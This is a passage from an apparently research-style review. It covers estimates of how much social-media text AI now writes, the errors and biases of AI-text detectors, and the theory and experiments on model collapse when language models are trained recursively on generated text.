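| Skobelev and colleagues | Post-trained | Survey answers and programs | One survey option or a program | Similarity between answers |

One possible explanation is the amount of text. The costs that Chakrabarty and colleagues report imply that each author's works contained about 1 million to 11 million tokens. A social-media user provides much less text. Pagan and colleagues used a sample of 100 replies to describe each user, which would be only 2,000 words at 20 words per reply. They could fine-tune on many users together, but this teaches a model more about how the group writes than about how one person does. However, among Chakrabarty and colleagues'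 30 authors, those with more text did not get better imitations, so quantity may matter little beyond some minimum.

A single sentence gives a classifier little evidence, which makes its accuracy in the social-media study more impressive. But the models in that study also had a harder task in one respect. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave their models detailed descriptions of what each passage should contain, so the models had to supply only the style. A model replying to a political post also has to supply the content, such as agreement, a joke or an insult. Since emotional tone was one of the clues that remained after every improvement, some of the remaining difference probably lies in what the replies expressed and not only in their wording.

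The starting model matters too. If fine-tuning works mainly by removing the assistant voice, a base model has less to gain from it, which fits the pattern Pagan and colleagues found. UserLM started from a base model and still improved a great deal, but it also had to learn a new role in an unfamiliar format. The method of fine-tuning is a less likely explanation. Pagan and colleagues adjusted only a small part of each model, but so did Skobelev and colleagues, who still restored the variety of survey answers. The order of the steps may have mattered more. In the social-media study, fine-tuning came last, when the prompt already contained the user's replies and relevant posts, so it had less to improve. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* compared fine-tuning with prompting alone and found a clearer benefit.

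The studies probably differ most in how they detected AI text. Pangram seems to respond mainly to the assistant style, as its low detection rate for base models suggested. Fine-tuning can remove that style while leaving or creating other patterns. Pagan and colleagues trained their classifier on the new replies, so it could learn whatever patterns remained. Chakrabarty and colleagues had one passage from each fine-tuned model, so they could not have trained such a classifier for each author or tested whether a model that imitates a novelist well once would write much the same passage again.

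## How much of social media is now written by AI

The assistant style that post-training produces now appears on social media, because people paste chatbot text into their posts and automated accounts publish it. A developer who collects social-media text for its informality may therefore be collecting the output of earlier models. Nobody can count these posts directly, so every estimate relies on a detector.

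### What people see in their feeds

The two largest measurements of 2026 come from companies that sell detectors. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, reports that as users of GPTZero's browser extension scrolled through their feeds between July and October, it flagged 18% of posts as AI and another 3% as a mixture of human and AI writing. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, describes 1,002,627 items from users of Pangram's extension who had agreed to share their results. Pangram counted each item once, excluded items of 50 words or fewer, and flagged 13.8% as entirely AI-generated.

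| Platform | GPTZero, July–October 2026 | Pangram, April–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | about 26% |
| Facebook | 25% | not included |
| X | 13% | 10% |
| Reddit | about 5% | 4.4% |
| YouTube | about 5% | not included |
| All items | 18% | 13.8% |

Pangram's LinkedIn figure is calculated from two others that Spero gives, LinkedIn's share of all items (a third) and its share of flagged items (62%). The companies' figures are fairly close for X and Reddit but not for LinkedIn. One reason may be that Pangram's LinkedIn items include comments, which it flagged less often than posts. The companies also used different detectors and covered different months and users.

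These are percentages of the posts that the extensions' users saw, not of all posts. Platforms choose which posts to show, and people who install an AI detector may read different things from other users. One user, a software engineer in Manchester, told Bloomberg that he doesn't open flagged posts, which might change what LinkedIn shows him (*AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown*, 2026). Both companies also benefit commercially from a high figure.

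The totals depend heavily on the mix of platforms. GPTZero's 18% happens to equal the plain average of its five platform figures, but its figure is about 5% for Reddit and 42% for LinkedIn. The mix also affects the trend. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the share of posts GPTZero flagged rose from about 10% early in the year to 19% by July and then levelled off, but the earlier figure covers only LinkedIn, X and Reddit. LinkedIn alone is a better guide to the trend. Bloomberg reports that the share there rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, though the extension's users may have changed in that time.

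Evidence from outside the extensions also points to a large change on LinkedIn. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used a detector called EditLens to score 995,629 public LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. EditLens rates each post from 0 to 1 by how heavily AI seems to have written or edited it. The recent posts scored 0.91 standard deviations higher than a sample from 2012 to 2022. This difference doesn't tell us what percentage of posts AI wrote, and because Pangram helped to develop EditLens, the study is not a fully independent check on Pangram's detector. But it does show that the change isn't explained only by who installs an extension.

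### What a crawler would collect

The share of AI text also varies with length within a platform. Pangram flagged 25.7% of items longer than 250 words, and GPTZero flagged 38% of posts between 1,000 and 2,000 characters. LinkedIn's long posts probably explain part of these rates, but Spero found that longer items were more likely to be AI-generated on four of the five platforms, all except the newsletter site Substack.

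Reddit shows how much the choice of text can matter. Pangram flagged 11.6% of the posts that open a discussion, while it classified 98.1% of replies as human. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit items, so the total should be roughly:

(0.28 × 11.6%) + (0.72 × 1.9%) ≈ 4.6%

That is close to the 4.4% that Spero reports. The small difference may arise because some of the remaining 1.9% of replies are only partly AI-written. A developer who collected only the opening posts would get more than twice the share of AI text in the whole sample, and about six times the share in the replies. An opening post was still 5.25 times as likely to be AI-generated as a reply of similar length, so length does not explain the difference between posts and replies.

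Common filters could raise the synthetic share, the fraction of training text that models wrote. Dolma, for example, excludes Reddit comments shorter than 500 characters. Using that minimum on Reddit today would probably raise the synthetic share, because people write nearly all the replies and most replies are short.

Filtering posts by popularity is unlikely to reduce the share of AI text much. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, found that AI-written text on Reddit received about as many votes as human text, and sometimes more. On LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author and found that each increase of 0.1 in the AI score went with 1.5% more reactions and comments, mostly because the AI-assisted posts were longer and contained fewer links. Authors whose AI scores rose over the study period posted 10.7% more often in its second half, while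 those whose scores barely changed posted 5.7% less often. The study can't show that AI caused the extra posts, since authors whose scores fell also posted slightly more. If it did, the AI share of posts would grow faster than the share of people using AI.

A general web crawl may contain a larger share of AI text than an archive of Reddit discussions. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. They also ranked websites by how many important sites linked to them. On the few hundred top-ranked sites, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the lowest group, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

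LinkedIn's high share of AI-written posts may have a limited effect on web crawls. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* notes that Common Crawl probably under-represents pages that require a login. A platform's owner, however, can train on all of the platform's posts if its terms allow it.

Pew's own estimate is much lower than that of Visokay and colleagues. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that Pew found significant signs of AI in 10% of 10,000 pages from July 2026. Unlike Visokay and colleagues, Pew looked only at pages in English and did not correct for detector mistakes. Pew also found such signs in about 2% of pages from five years earlier, before ChatGPT existed, so the detector probably flagged many of those pages by mistake.

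### How detector errors change the totals

A detector makes two kinds of mistake, missing some AI text and flagging some human text. Together they determine the result:

flagged share = (AI share × detection rate) + (human share × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. On a platform where AI writes 42% of posts, it would flag about 38%, and almost all the flags would be right. Where AI writes only 2%, it would flag 2.8%, and about a third of the flags would be wrong. A few false alarms therefore make little difference to LinkedIn's figure, but they might make the figure for Reddit replies unreliable. Visokay and colleagues dealt with this by estimating error rates separately for different languages, text lengths and kinds of site, using pages from before 2022 to measure false alarms.

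The best detectors now make few mistakes on longer texts. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of them in 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, all written before 2022, and caught nearly everything that three leading models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models imitated a particular author's style from five sample passages, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations and GPTZero missed 11%. The companies' figures for long posts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

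This test provides little evidence about typical replies. The human passages came from well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and were about ten times as long as the shortest items in Pangram's social-media sample. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that Pangram made slightly more errors on short passages. Researchers usually leave out the shortest texts because a reply like "ugh same" contains almost no evidence for a detector to use. As a result, nobody has a good estimate of how many short remarks in ordinary online conversation are written by AI.

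Posts written by a person and an AI together are harder to count, because the count depends partly on what qualifies as AI-written. Someone might write "my basil keeps dying, what am i doing wrong" and ask a chatbot to tidy it up. The chatbot might return "Despite regular care, my basil plants continue to struggle. What could be causing this?" The question still comes from a person who wants an answer, but a model trained on the post would learn the chatbot's style. On X, Pangram classified 23.9% of long articles as entirely AI-generated and another 22.9% as mixed or AI-assisted, so counting both nearly doubles the total. Visokay and colleagues include edited text in their 24%, which is another reason not to compare it directly with Pangram's 13.8%.

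### False accusations

Detectors can also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from communities for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general communities. After they adjusted for features such as length, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for posts from the autistic communities. When they cut every post to 300 words, the odds were 50% higher.

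The researchers could not confirm who was autistic, or that a person wrote every post. Their detector was built to recognise GPT-2 text and is far weaker than current ones, so the result may not apply to Pangram or GPTZero. But a developer who used a biased detector to filter AI text out of training data would remove some people's writing more often than others'.

People also mistake real content for AI. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members judge whether images, videos and audio clips are real. In 285 cases where the person posting knew the answer, the community's combined verdict was right 72.3% of the time. It labeled 55 of the 166 real items as AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI items. Over about a year, the odds of mistaking a real item for AI rose by roughly 16% a month. The study did not cover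 written posts, but it suggests that people can become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. Counting users' complaints would therefore be a poor way to measure how much AI text there is.

### Academic estimates for Reddit

University researchers have generally found less AI text on Reddit than the detector companies' figures might suggest, although they studied earlier years. La Cava and colleagues examined 51 popular communities from 2022 to 2024. They kept only texts of at least 250 tokens, about 9 million comments and 2 million opening posts, and counted a text as AI-written only if the detector was at least 99% sure. By this strict standard, AI text was marginal overall, but it reached 8.5% of comments on r/teenagers in February 2023 and 6.3% on r/askscience that July. It never exceeded 1.3% on r/politics, perhaps because people go there to express their own views.

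Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, used the same detector, Fast-DetectGPT, but compared average scores from 2021–22 with those from 2024–25 instead of labelling individual posts. A higher score means that a text is more machine-like, because its word choices are closer to those a language model would expect. Any constant tendency to misjudge a community's writers would affect both periods and cancel out.

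On average, the scores fell slightly. Ibrahim and Zaki also had four models write posts for real Reddit titles, and these scored between 1.56 and 2.48 points higher than human posts. If models had written 10% of the later posts, the average should have risen by about 0.16 to 0.25 points, other things being equal, but it fell by 0.10 in communities that give practical advice and by 0.155 in hobby communities. The smaller fall in the advice communities suggests that the share of AI posts grew by 2–3 percentage points more there than in the hobby communities. The researchers cannot say what share of posts was AI-written in either group, and a change in how people write could have hidden some of the increase.

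The detector was much less useful for comments. Given one human comment and one from a model, it correctly gave the model's comment the higher score 79% of the time for GPT-4o, but only 55–66% of the time for the other three models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A second detector did better but still performed poorly on two of the four models. The lack of a visible increase in AI comments is therefore weak evidence that there was none. La Cava and colleagues' figures for comments may also be too low for this reason, although their comments were longer and so easier to classify.

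| Source | Period | Reddit texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava and colleagues | 2022–2024 | At least 250 tokens, 51 communities | Marginal overall, with peaks of up to 8.5% of comments |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 2021–22 and 2024–25 | At least 200 characters, about 150 communities | No visible rise in scores |
| Spero | April–July 2026 | Over 50 words, seen by extension users | 11.6% of opening posts, under 2% of replies |
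| Cui | July–October 2026 | Seen by extension users | About 5% of posts |

These results could all be right if AI text was rare in most communities until 2025 and then became more common in opening posts, while people kept writing most of the replies. But the studies used different detectors and covered different communities, and none used one method across the whole period, so the apparent rise between 2025 and 2026 is uncertain.

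### When people adopt AI phrasing

AI can also influence the posts people write themselves. Someone who reads chatbot answers every day may start using AI phrasing in their own posts. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) point out in *Technohybridism* that this can happen even if no developer trains a model on another model's output, and that it affects later training data.

The most direct evidence that people pick up language models' vocabulary comes from speech. As Liapis and Panagopoulos summarise it, a study by Yakura and colleagues found that words typical of language models have become more frequent in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release. People also adopted a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure to them. Speech is useful evidence because people can't paste a chatbot's answer into a spontaneous conversation. With written text, such as the biomedical abstracts in which "delve"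 became common, it is hard to tell whether authors picked up the word or used a model to write.

Other experiments they review show that AI affects how people write while they are using it. Predictive text led people to write shorter and more predictable picture captions, and AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Most of these studies covered a single session, so they don't show whether the effects lasted. Even a lasting change in a community's language might have happened anyway, because words go in and out of fashion without AI.

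Some people may instead avoid words associated with AI, for fear of being accused of using it. Participants in Juzek and Ward's rating experiment seemed wary of "delve". The Reddit scores also don't show people there writing in a more machine-like way overall, although adopting a few fashionable words would barely change the scores. This second route is plausible and has some experimental support, but nobody has yet measured its size on social media.

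If this became common, it would be a difficult problem for developers. A perfect detector would correctly classify these posts as human-written, so a filter that removed AI-written text would keep them. Checking that a real person runs the account would not help either.

### What the platforms are doing

LinkedIn has responded most visibly. It had previously encouraged AI writing with a button that drafted or "enhanced" posts, but in July 2026 it announced a button labelled "seems like AI slop", which more than a million people clicked in the first two weeks. Rogelberg reports that the company also planned to replace the "enhance" feature with a proofreading tool and to expand profile verification. In August LinkedIn said members were seeing 40% fewer posts that it classified as slop than a few weeks earlier.

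In November LinkedIn extended the effort to comments. It now ranks suspected AI comments lower instead of deleting them, and notifies post authors only about comments it considers high-quality (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*). In the company's tests, this cut views of "slop comments" by more than 20%.

GPTZero's figures do not show a comparable improvement. It flagged 42% of LinkedIn posts in July and 42% over July to October as a whole. LinkedIn may have reduced the worst posts without much affecting the rest, since it is targeting low-quality content, not all AI-assisted writing. Even if the ranking works well for readers, it makes little difference to training data, because a post that hardly anyone sees is still on the site, and a developer with access to LinkedIn's data could collect it.

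Substack has partnered with Pangram to let readers scan posts and comments for an estimate of how much AI contributed to them. The text stays up, and readers decide for themselves how to treat it.

Reddit announced new human-verification requirements in March 2026 to counter bots. Spero credits Reddit's spam rules with removing accounts that generate replies automatically, but argues that limits on posting frequency don't catch AI-written opening posts, which are fewer than replies and reach more people. Verification can also miss AI-written text, because a person can pass the check and then paste in a chatbot's answer.

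## How recursive training loses rare language

Once a developer has trained a new model on AI-written posts, people may post that model's output too, and another developer may collect it. Researchers study a simplified version of this cycle:

1. Train a model on text written by people.
2. Have the model write a new set of texts.
3. Train the next model on those texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Each round of training is called a generation. The strictest version is a closed loop, in which no human text enters after the first step. Most of the early results come from closed loops, which are the easiest case to analyse. Real training data mixes human and model-generated text, and new data may be added to the old instead of replacing it, as *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* argues. Models train on one another's output as well as their own, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively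 on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines this case.

### Three errors and two stages

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion*, after first calling the effect "model dementia". In the *Nature* version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), they trace the collapse to three errors that can build up over generations of models.

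The main error comes from finite samples. Any set of texts a model writes is only a sample of what it could write, so some of what it has learned will be missing by chance. With unlimited text, this error would disappear.

The second error comes from models that are too limited to match the shape of the data. If the data has two peaks and the model can only fit a curve with one, the model will put a lot of probability in the gap between the peaks, where there is little data. On its own, this error happens only once, because the next one-peaked model can copy the first one exactly.

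The third is imperfect learning. Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training may not fit it to the data exactly.

Shumailov and colleagues also distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, the model starts to lose the "tails" of the distribution, the improbable things people occasionally write. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. Early collapse would be easy to miss on a forum, because regional slang and odd jokes might become rarer while the usual replies stayed the same.

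### How a word disappears

Suppose a slang word makes up 1 in 10,000 of the words a model writes, and the next model trains on a sample of 20,000 words. The word should appear twice on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.135

So the word is missing about 13.5% of the time. When it is, a next model that only counts words will give it a probability of zero. That model can never write the word, so the word won't appear in the training data of any later model in the loop. A word that makes up 1 in 100 words should appear 200 times, and the chance of missing it is negligible.

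A word that survives the first round can still disappear later. If it happens to appear once instead of twice, the next model will use it half as often, and nothing in the loop pulls its frequency back up. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long this takes. For a fairly rare word, the chance that it has gone by generation k is approximately:

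exp(−c × gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ)

Here c is the number of times the word occurs in the original text, and every generation has the same number of words. The formula gives these results:

| Occurrences in the original text | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 10 | Gone after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 71% | 96% |
| 20 | almost never | 3% | 68% |
| 200 | almost never | almost never | 2% |

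A word ten times as common therefore lasts about ten times as long. Suresh and colleagues also tested their theory on simple models that predict each word from the few before it. They started with Wikipedia text and produced a million tokens in each generation. The number of different tokens that survived stayed close to the theory's predictions.

Modern training sets contain trillions of tokens, so chance alone would take an extremely long time to remove an ordinary word. Particular uses of a word are easier to lose. "Heh" is fairly common across the web, but it may be very rare as a reply to someone whose basil has died, so a model can stop using it that way while still using it elsewhere.

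### From less variety to none

The same process reduces variety even before any word disappears. One convenient measure of variety is the chance that two words drawn at random will be different. This equals 1 − Σp², where Σp² is the sum of every word's squared probability. Skobelev and colleagues used Σp² itself, which is called the collision probability.

Suppose the next model estimates each probability from n words. The estimate, written p̂, is right on average. But it varies from sample to sample, and this makes its average square (written E[p̂²]) slightly larger than p²:

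E[p̂²] = p² + p(1 − p)/n

Adding up over all words gives:

E[Σp̂²] = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) Σp²

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the expected diversity of the next generation:

1 − E[Σp̂²] = (1 − 1/n)(1 − Σp²)

Each generation therefore multiplies the expected diversity by (1 − 1/n). With 100 words per generation, it falls by 1% each generation and halves after 69. With a million words, it takes about 693,000 generations to halve.

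Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive this result in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* using a simple language model that counts which token follows each context, meaning the text just before it. They prove that if every generation trains only on the previous one's output, the model will eventually give a single token a probability of 100% in any particular context, which they call total collapse. A token's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. If people answer a certain kind of joke with "lol" 60% of the time, "lol" has a 60% chance of becoming the only answer, and there is a 40% chance that a less popular answer does so instead.

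They also derive lower and upper limits on how long this takes. If a context occurs n = 100 times in each generation's text and the initial diversity is 0.9, total collapse should take between about 90 and 8,900 generations on average. In their simulations, the time grew roughly in proportion to n, which is nearer the lower limit. Because n counts only the examples of one context, it can be small for an unusual situation even in a huge corpus.

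Seddik and colleagues describe the closed loop, in which later generations train only on generated text, as a worst case that is unlikely in practice. They also tested it on a small neural model trained to generate Shakespearean text one character at a time. Later generations' predictions moved further and further from the first generation's. This result is consistent with the theory, but it shows drift rather than total collapse.

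### Fitting a bell curve again and again

Much of the theory uses a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, instead of words. A bell curve might roughly describe how formality varies across a set of posts. Its mean is the average formality, and its variance measures how widely the posts differ. In each generation, the model draws n numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them.

The standard "maximum likelihood" method calculates variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This slightly underestimates the true variance, because the sample mean sits closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. On average the result is (n − 1)/n of the true value. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is therefore:

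0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

So the expected variance falls to about 37% of its original value. Statisticians can correct the underestimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. This correction doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, with a fixed sample size, the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1.

Both statements can be true because a few runs with very large variance can keep the average up even when the variance shrinks in most runs. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, repeated a similar loop 10,000 times with n = 100 and an initial variance of 1. They treated the mean as known, so the variance estimate needed no correction. The variance was below 0.05 in about 10% of runs after 100 generations and in over 70% after 500, but in at least one run it had risen above 10,000. Xu and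 colleagues argue that the likely outcome matters more to developers than the average, because a company would normally train one series of models, not thousands in parallel.

### How much text would prevent the drift

Xu and colleagues describe recursive training as a random walk. Each generation shifts the model's estimates slightly in a random direction, and larger samples make the shifts smaller. Some shifts bring the estimates closer to the truth, so a later model can by chance be better than an earlier one, but the errors tend to grow over many generations.

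The simplest case is the mean of a bell curve with a variance of 1. Its expected squared error is the sum of the contributions from each sample:

1/n₀ + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …

Here n₀ is the number of human examples and the other n's are the sizes of the generated samples. If there are 100 human examples, the result depends on how quickly the later samples grow:

| Size of generated sample number t | Error after 100 rounds of fitting | If the loop continues forever |
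|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |
| 100 × t | 0.06 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| 100 × t² | 0.026 | Levels off near 0.026 |
| 100 × 2^t | 0.02 | Levels off at 0.02 |

The number of samples has to grow faster than linearly, because linear growth gives the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit. Shumailov and colleagues found this for a bell curve in 2023, and Xu and colleagues extended it to a broad class of models. *Context Collapse* (2026) finds the same threshold for keeping the variance from shrinking to zero.

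Bias makes the requirement stricter because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. In one example from Xu and colleagues, each estimate is slightly too high, and the samples must grow faster than t² to keep the model close to the truth. A language model that favours safe phrasing in every generation has a similar bias, though the theorem does not cover language models directly.

These thresholds apply to loops that run forever and receive no new human data. With a million examples per generation, the error in the table's first row would be only 0.0001 after 100 rounds. Fresh human data changes the requirement. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) shows that a bell-curve loop can avoid collapse even as the fresh data dwindles.

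### Neural models and cautious decoding

Three things should slow the loss of rare language in neural language models. A model gives every token in its vocabulary at least a tiny probability, so a word that is missing from one training set rarely becomes impossible to generate. The model can also learn how to use a word from similar words and contexts. And developers often start each round of training from a model already pretrained on human text, where the word may have appeared thousands of times.

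The same flexibility can introduce mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a neural model may also give some probability to text that would never occur in the original data. If the model generates such text, the next model learns it as though it were genuine.

Decoding, the procedure that picks words from the model's probabilities, can remove much of the protection neural models have against losing rare words. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely words until their probabilities reach a chosen total and discards the rest. Suppose the next word in a reply is "lol" with a probability of 60%, "haha" with 31%, "lmao" with 6% and "heh" with 3%. If the chosen total is 90%, the program keeps only "lol" and "haha". The model still gives the other two some probability, but it will never write them there, so its output will contain no examples of them in that context for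 the next model to train on.

A low temperature narrows the choice more gradually. Suppose a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.9, it writes the less likely word 8% of the time. If each new model learns the previous model's output frequencies perfectly and also writes at 0.9, that word's share falls to about 0.2% after ten generations. A larger sample would not prevent this decline, because finite-sample error does not cause it.

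In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out how the missing tail of rare words affects later models. In natural language, a few words are very common and a great many are rare. Zipf's law describes this pattern. It says that the probability of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to i^(−β), so probabilities fall faster when β is higher. A sample of T₀ words contains roughly the T₀^(1/β) most common words. With β = 3/2, a sample of a million words would cover about the 10,000 most common.

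In their simplest model, a learner gets an item right if it has seen it before and wrong otherwise. If the learner trains on T items of generated text in which only the k most common items can occur, its error on human text is approximately:

T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1))

The first part shrinks as the training set grows, but the second part does not. With β = 3/2, k = 10,000 and constant factors left out, the formula gives:

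| Training items | Error with human text | Error with generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.01 |

Extra generated text soon stops helping because it repeats the same 10,000 items. This matters because developers rely on scaling, the fairly steady improvement from training on more data. When several generations of models each lose some rare language, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of generations.

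Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a much larger model than most early studies used. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text split into about 2.2 million sequences of 128 tokens. The model then generated the last 32 tokens of each sequence from the first 96, and the next generation trained on those 32. The first generated dataset was still useful for training, though less so than the original, and the second was much less useful. They used a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 90% throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from decoding and how much from finite samples.

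### The OPT-125m experiment

In the best-known experiment on recursive training of language models, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, the smallest version of Meta's OPT, with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model then generated 64 new tokens to follow it. This produced an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They ran the whole series five times.

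The researchers generated text with beam search, keeping the five most promising continuations at each step. This method strongly favours probable text, so the experiment is a harsh test of whether rare language survives.

Fine-tuning on real WikiText-2 articles lowered the model's perplexity on the test articles from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose to 53 by generation 9, according to *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Shumailov and colleagues reported that performance worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, perplexity reached only 37. These models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not account for the whole difference.

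The damage was partial. Even with a perplexity of 53, the ninth model predicted the articles much better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning. The prompts also came from the original articles in every generation, which probably kept the text closer to human writing than a fully closed loop would have.

Later models increasingly generated text to which the first model gave a high probability, as the theory of disappearing tails predicts. But they also wrote some passages that the first model would almost never have produced. For example, after a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage about church architecture, while the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

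Repetition of this kind was common, so Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising it. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original. They concluded that repetition was not the cause of collapse, but the test does not isolate the effect of repetition well, because the penalty also forced the models to choose worse continuations.

Because of the cost, they did not train any language models from scratch. In 2023 they described their results as only early signs of collapse. The experiment showed that the effect can occur in a language model, but not how quickly a much larger model would lose rare language, or whether it would lose any when trained on a normal mixture of text.

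### Why some loops fail so quickly

The theory predicts a slow decline, but some experiments have produced heavy repetition within a few generations. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one form of this repetition to the software that generates the text. A program chooses words using random numbers, and a starting value called a seed determines which numbers it gets. When researchers gave the popular program vLLM one seed for a whole batch of texts, it used the same random numbers for every text. Reusing that seed in the next generation favored the same words again, after training had already made them more likely.

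Liu and Han tested eight base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 short prompts, a filter kept 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. To measure lexical diversity, they calculated the share of four-word sequences that were distinct. These are the results for one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, after three generations:

| Random numbers | Share of distinct sequences, start → end |
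|---|---|
| Same for all texts, repeated every generation | 0.98 → 0.15 |
| Same for all texts, new every generation | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| Different for each text, repeated every generation | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Different for each text, new every generation | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Seven of the eight models fell to between 0.05 and 0.38 with shared, repeated random numbers, but stayed at 0.98 or above when each text had different numbers. Data released with an earlier, peer-reviewed study of model collapse also show signs of the problem, so some published results may exaggerate how fast diversity disappears. Repeated random numbers can't explain the OPT-125m results, because beam search doesn't use random numbers to choose words.

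With the seeds fixed, five of the models still drifted slowly, much as the theory predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations, even though almost all of their four-word sequences remained distinct.

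## What recursive training does to style and to social-media text

Chance and cautious decoding explain why recursive training loses rare language, but not which features of writing, such as questions or slang, disappear first. Several experiments have tracked particular features across model generations. Most use stories, essays or encyclopedia articles, and one uses tweets and Reddit posts.

### Wording, grammar and meaning

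Guo, Shang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023). The tasks were summarising news, completing the abstracts of scientific papers, and writing stories from prompts on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on human-written examples. The model then wrote a replacement for every example, and they trained a fresh copy of the base model on the replacements. They repeated this until they had six models per task.

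Besides lexical and semantic diversity, they measured syntactic diversity, which is variety of grammar. A parser turned each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations, and the researchers calculated how much the trees differed. These are the scores for stories, where higher means more varied:

| | Human stories | Model 1 (trained on human stories) | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 2.23% | 0.84% | 0.61% |
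| Distinct three-word sequences | 70.6% | 44.2% | 38.6% |
| Syntactic diversity | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Semantic diversity | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Most of the loss of variety in wording came before any recursion. Model 1 was trained only on human stories, but its own stories contained far fewer distinct word sequences than those did, and the next five rounds reduced the number much less. Variety in grammar fell only slightly at first, then by more than half. The stories remained about as varied in meaning throughout, although the sentences within each story became less coherent with one another.

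Syntactic diversity in the scientific abstracts rose above the human level by the third model, and the sixth model's abstracts were still slightly more varied than the first's. Guo, Shang and colleagues' conclusion that creative tasks lose diversity fastest holds for grammar but not for word sequences. From Model 1 to Model 6, the share of distinct three-word sequences fell by 39% for abstracts and 28% for news, compared with 13% for stories. The team also sampled words much more cautiously for news than for stories, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the sampling settings.

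Recursive training can exaggerate a harmless habit. Papers in this field often end their abstracts with a link to the code. In one sequence of generated abstracts, the fifth model produced an abstract with one invented link after another. Something similar might happen on a forum with "hope this helps", which would sound odd if it ended every reply.

In the story task, adding a little unseen human writing in each round barely slowed the decline, and discarding the 20% of stories that a grammar classifier scored lowest made it worse.

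### More "however", fewer questions

Diversity scores cannot show which features of a style are disappearing. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, counted 17 features in the output of five base models: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and three sizes of Pythia, with between 124 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Each went through eleven generations, numbered 0 to 10. In each one, the model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them, with no human text added. These are some of the changes in how often GPT-2 used each feature:

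| Feature | Structural depth | Change by generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives ("however", "moreover") | 0 | +126% |
| Hedges ("perhaps", "somewhat") | 0 | +44% |
| Em-dashes | 0 | +29% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Regular past tense ("walked") | 1 | +80% |
| Semicolons | 1 | −64% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
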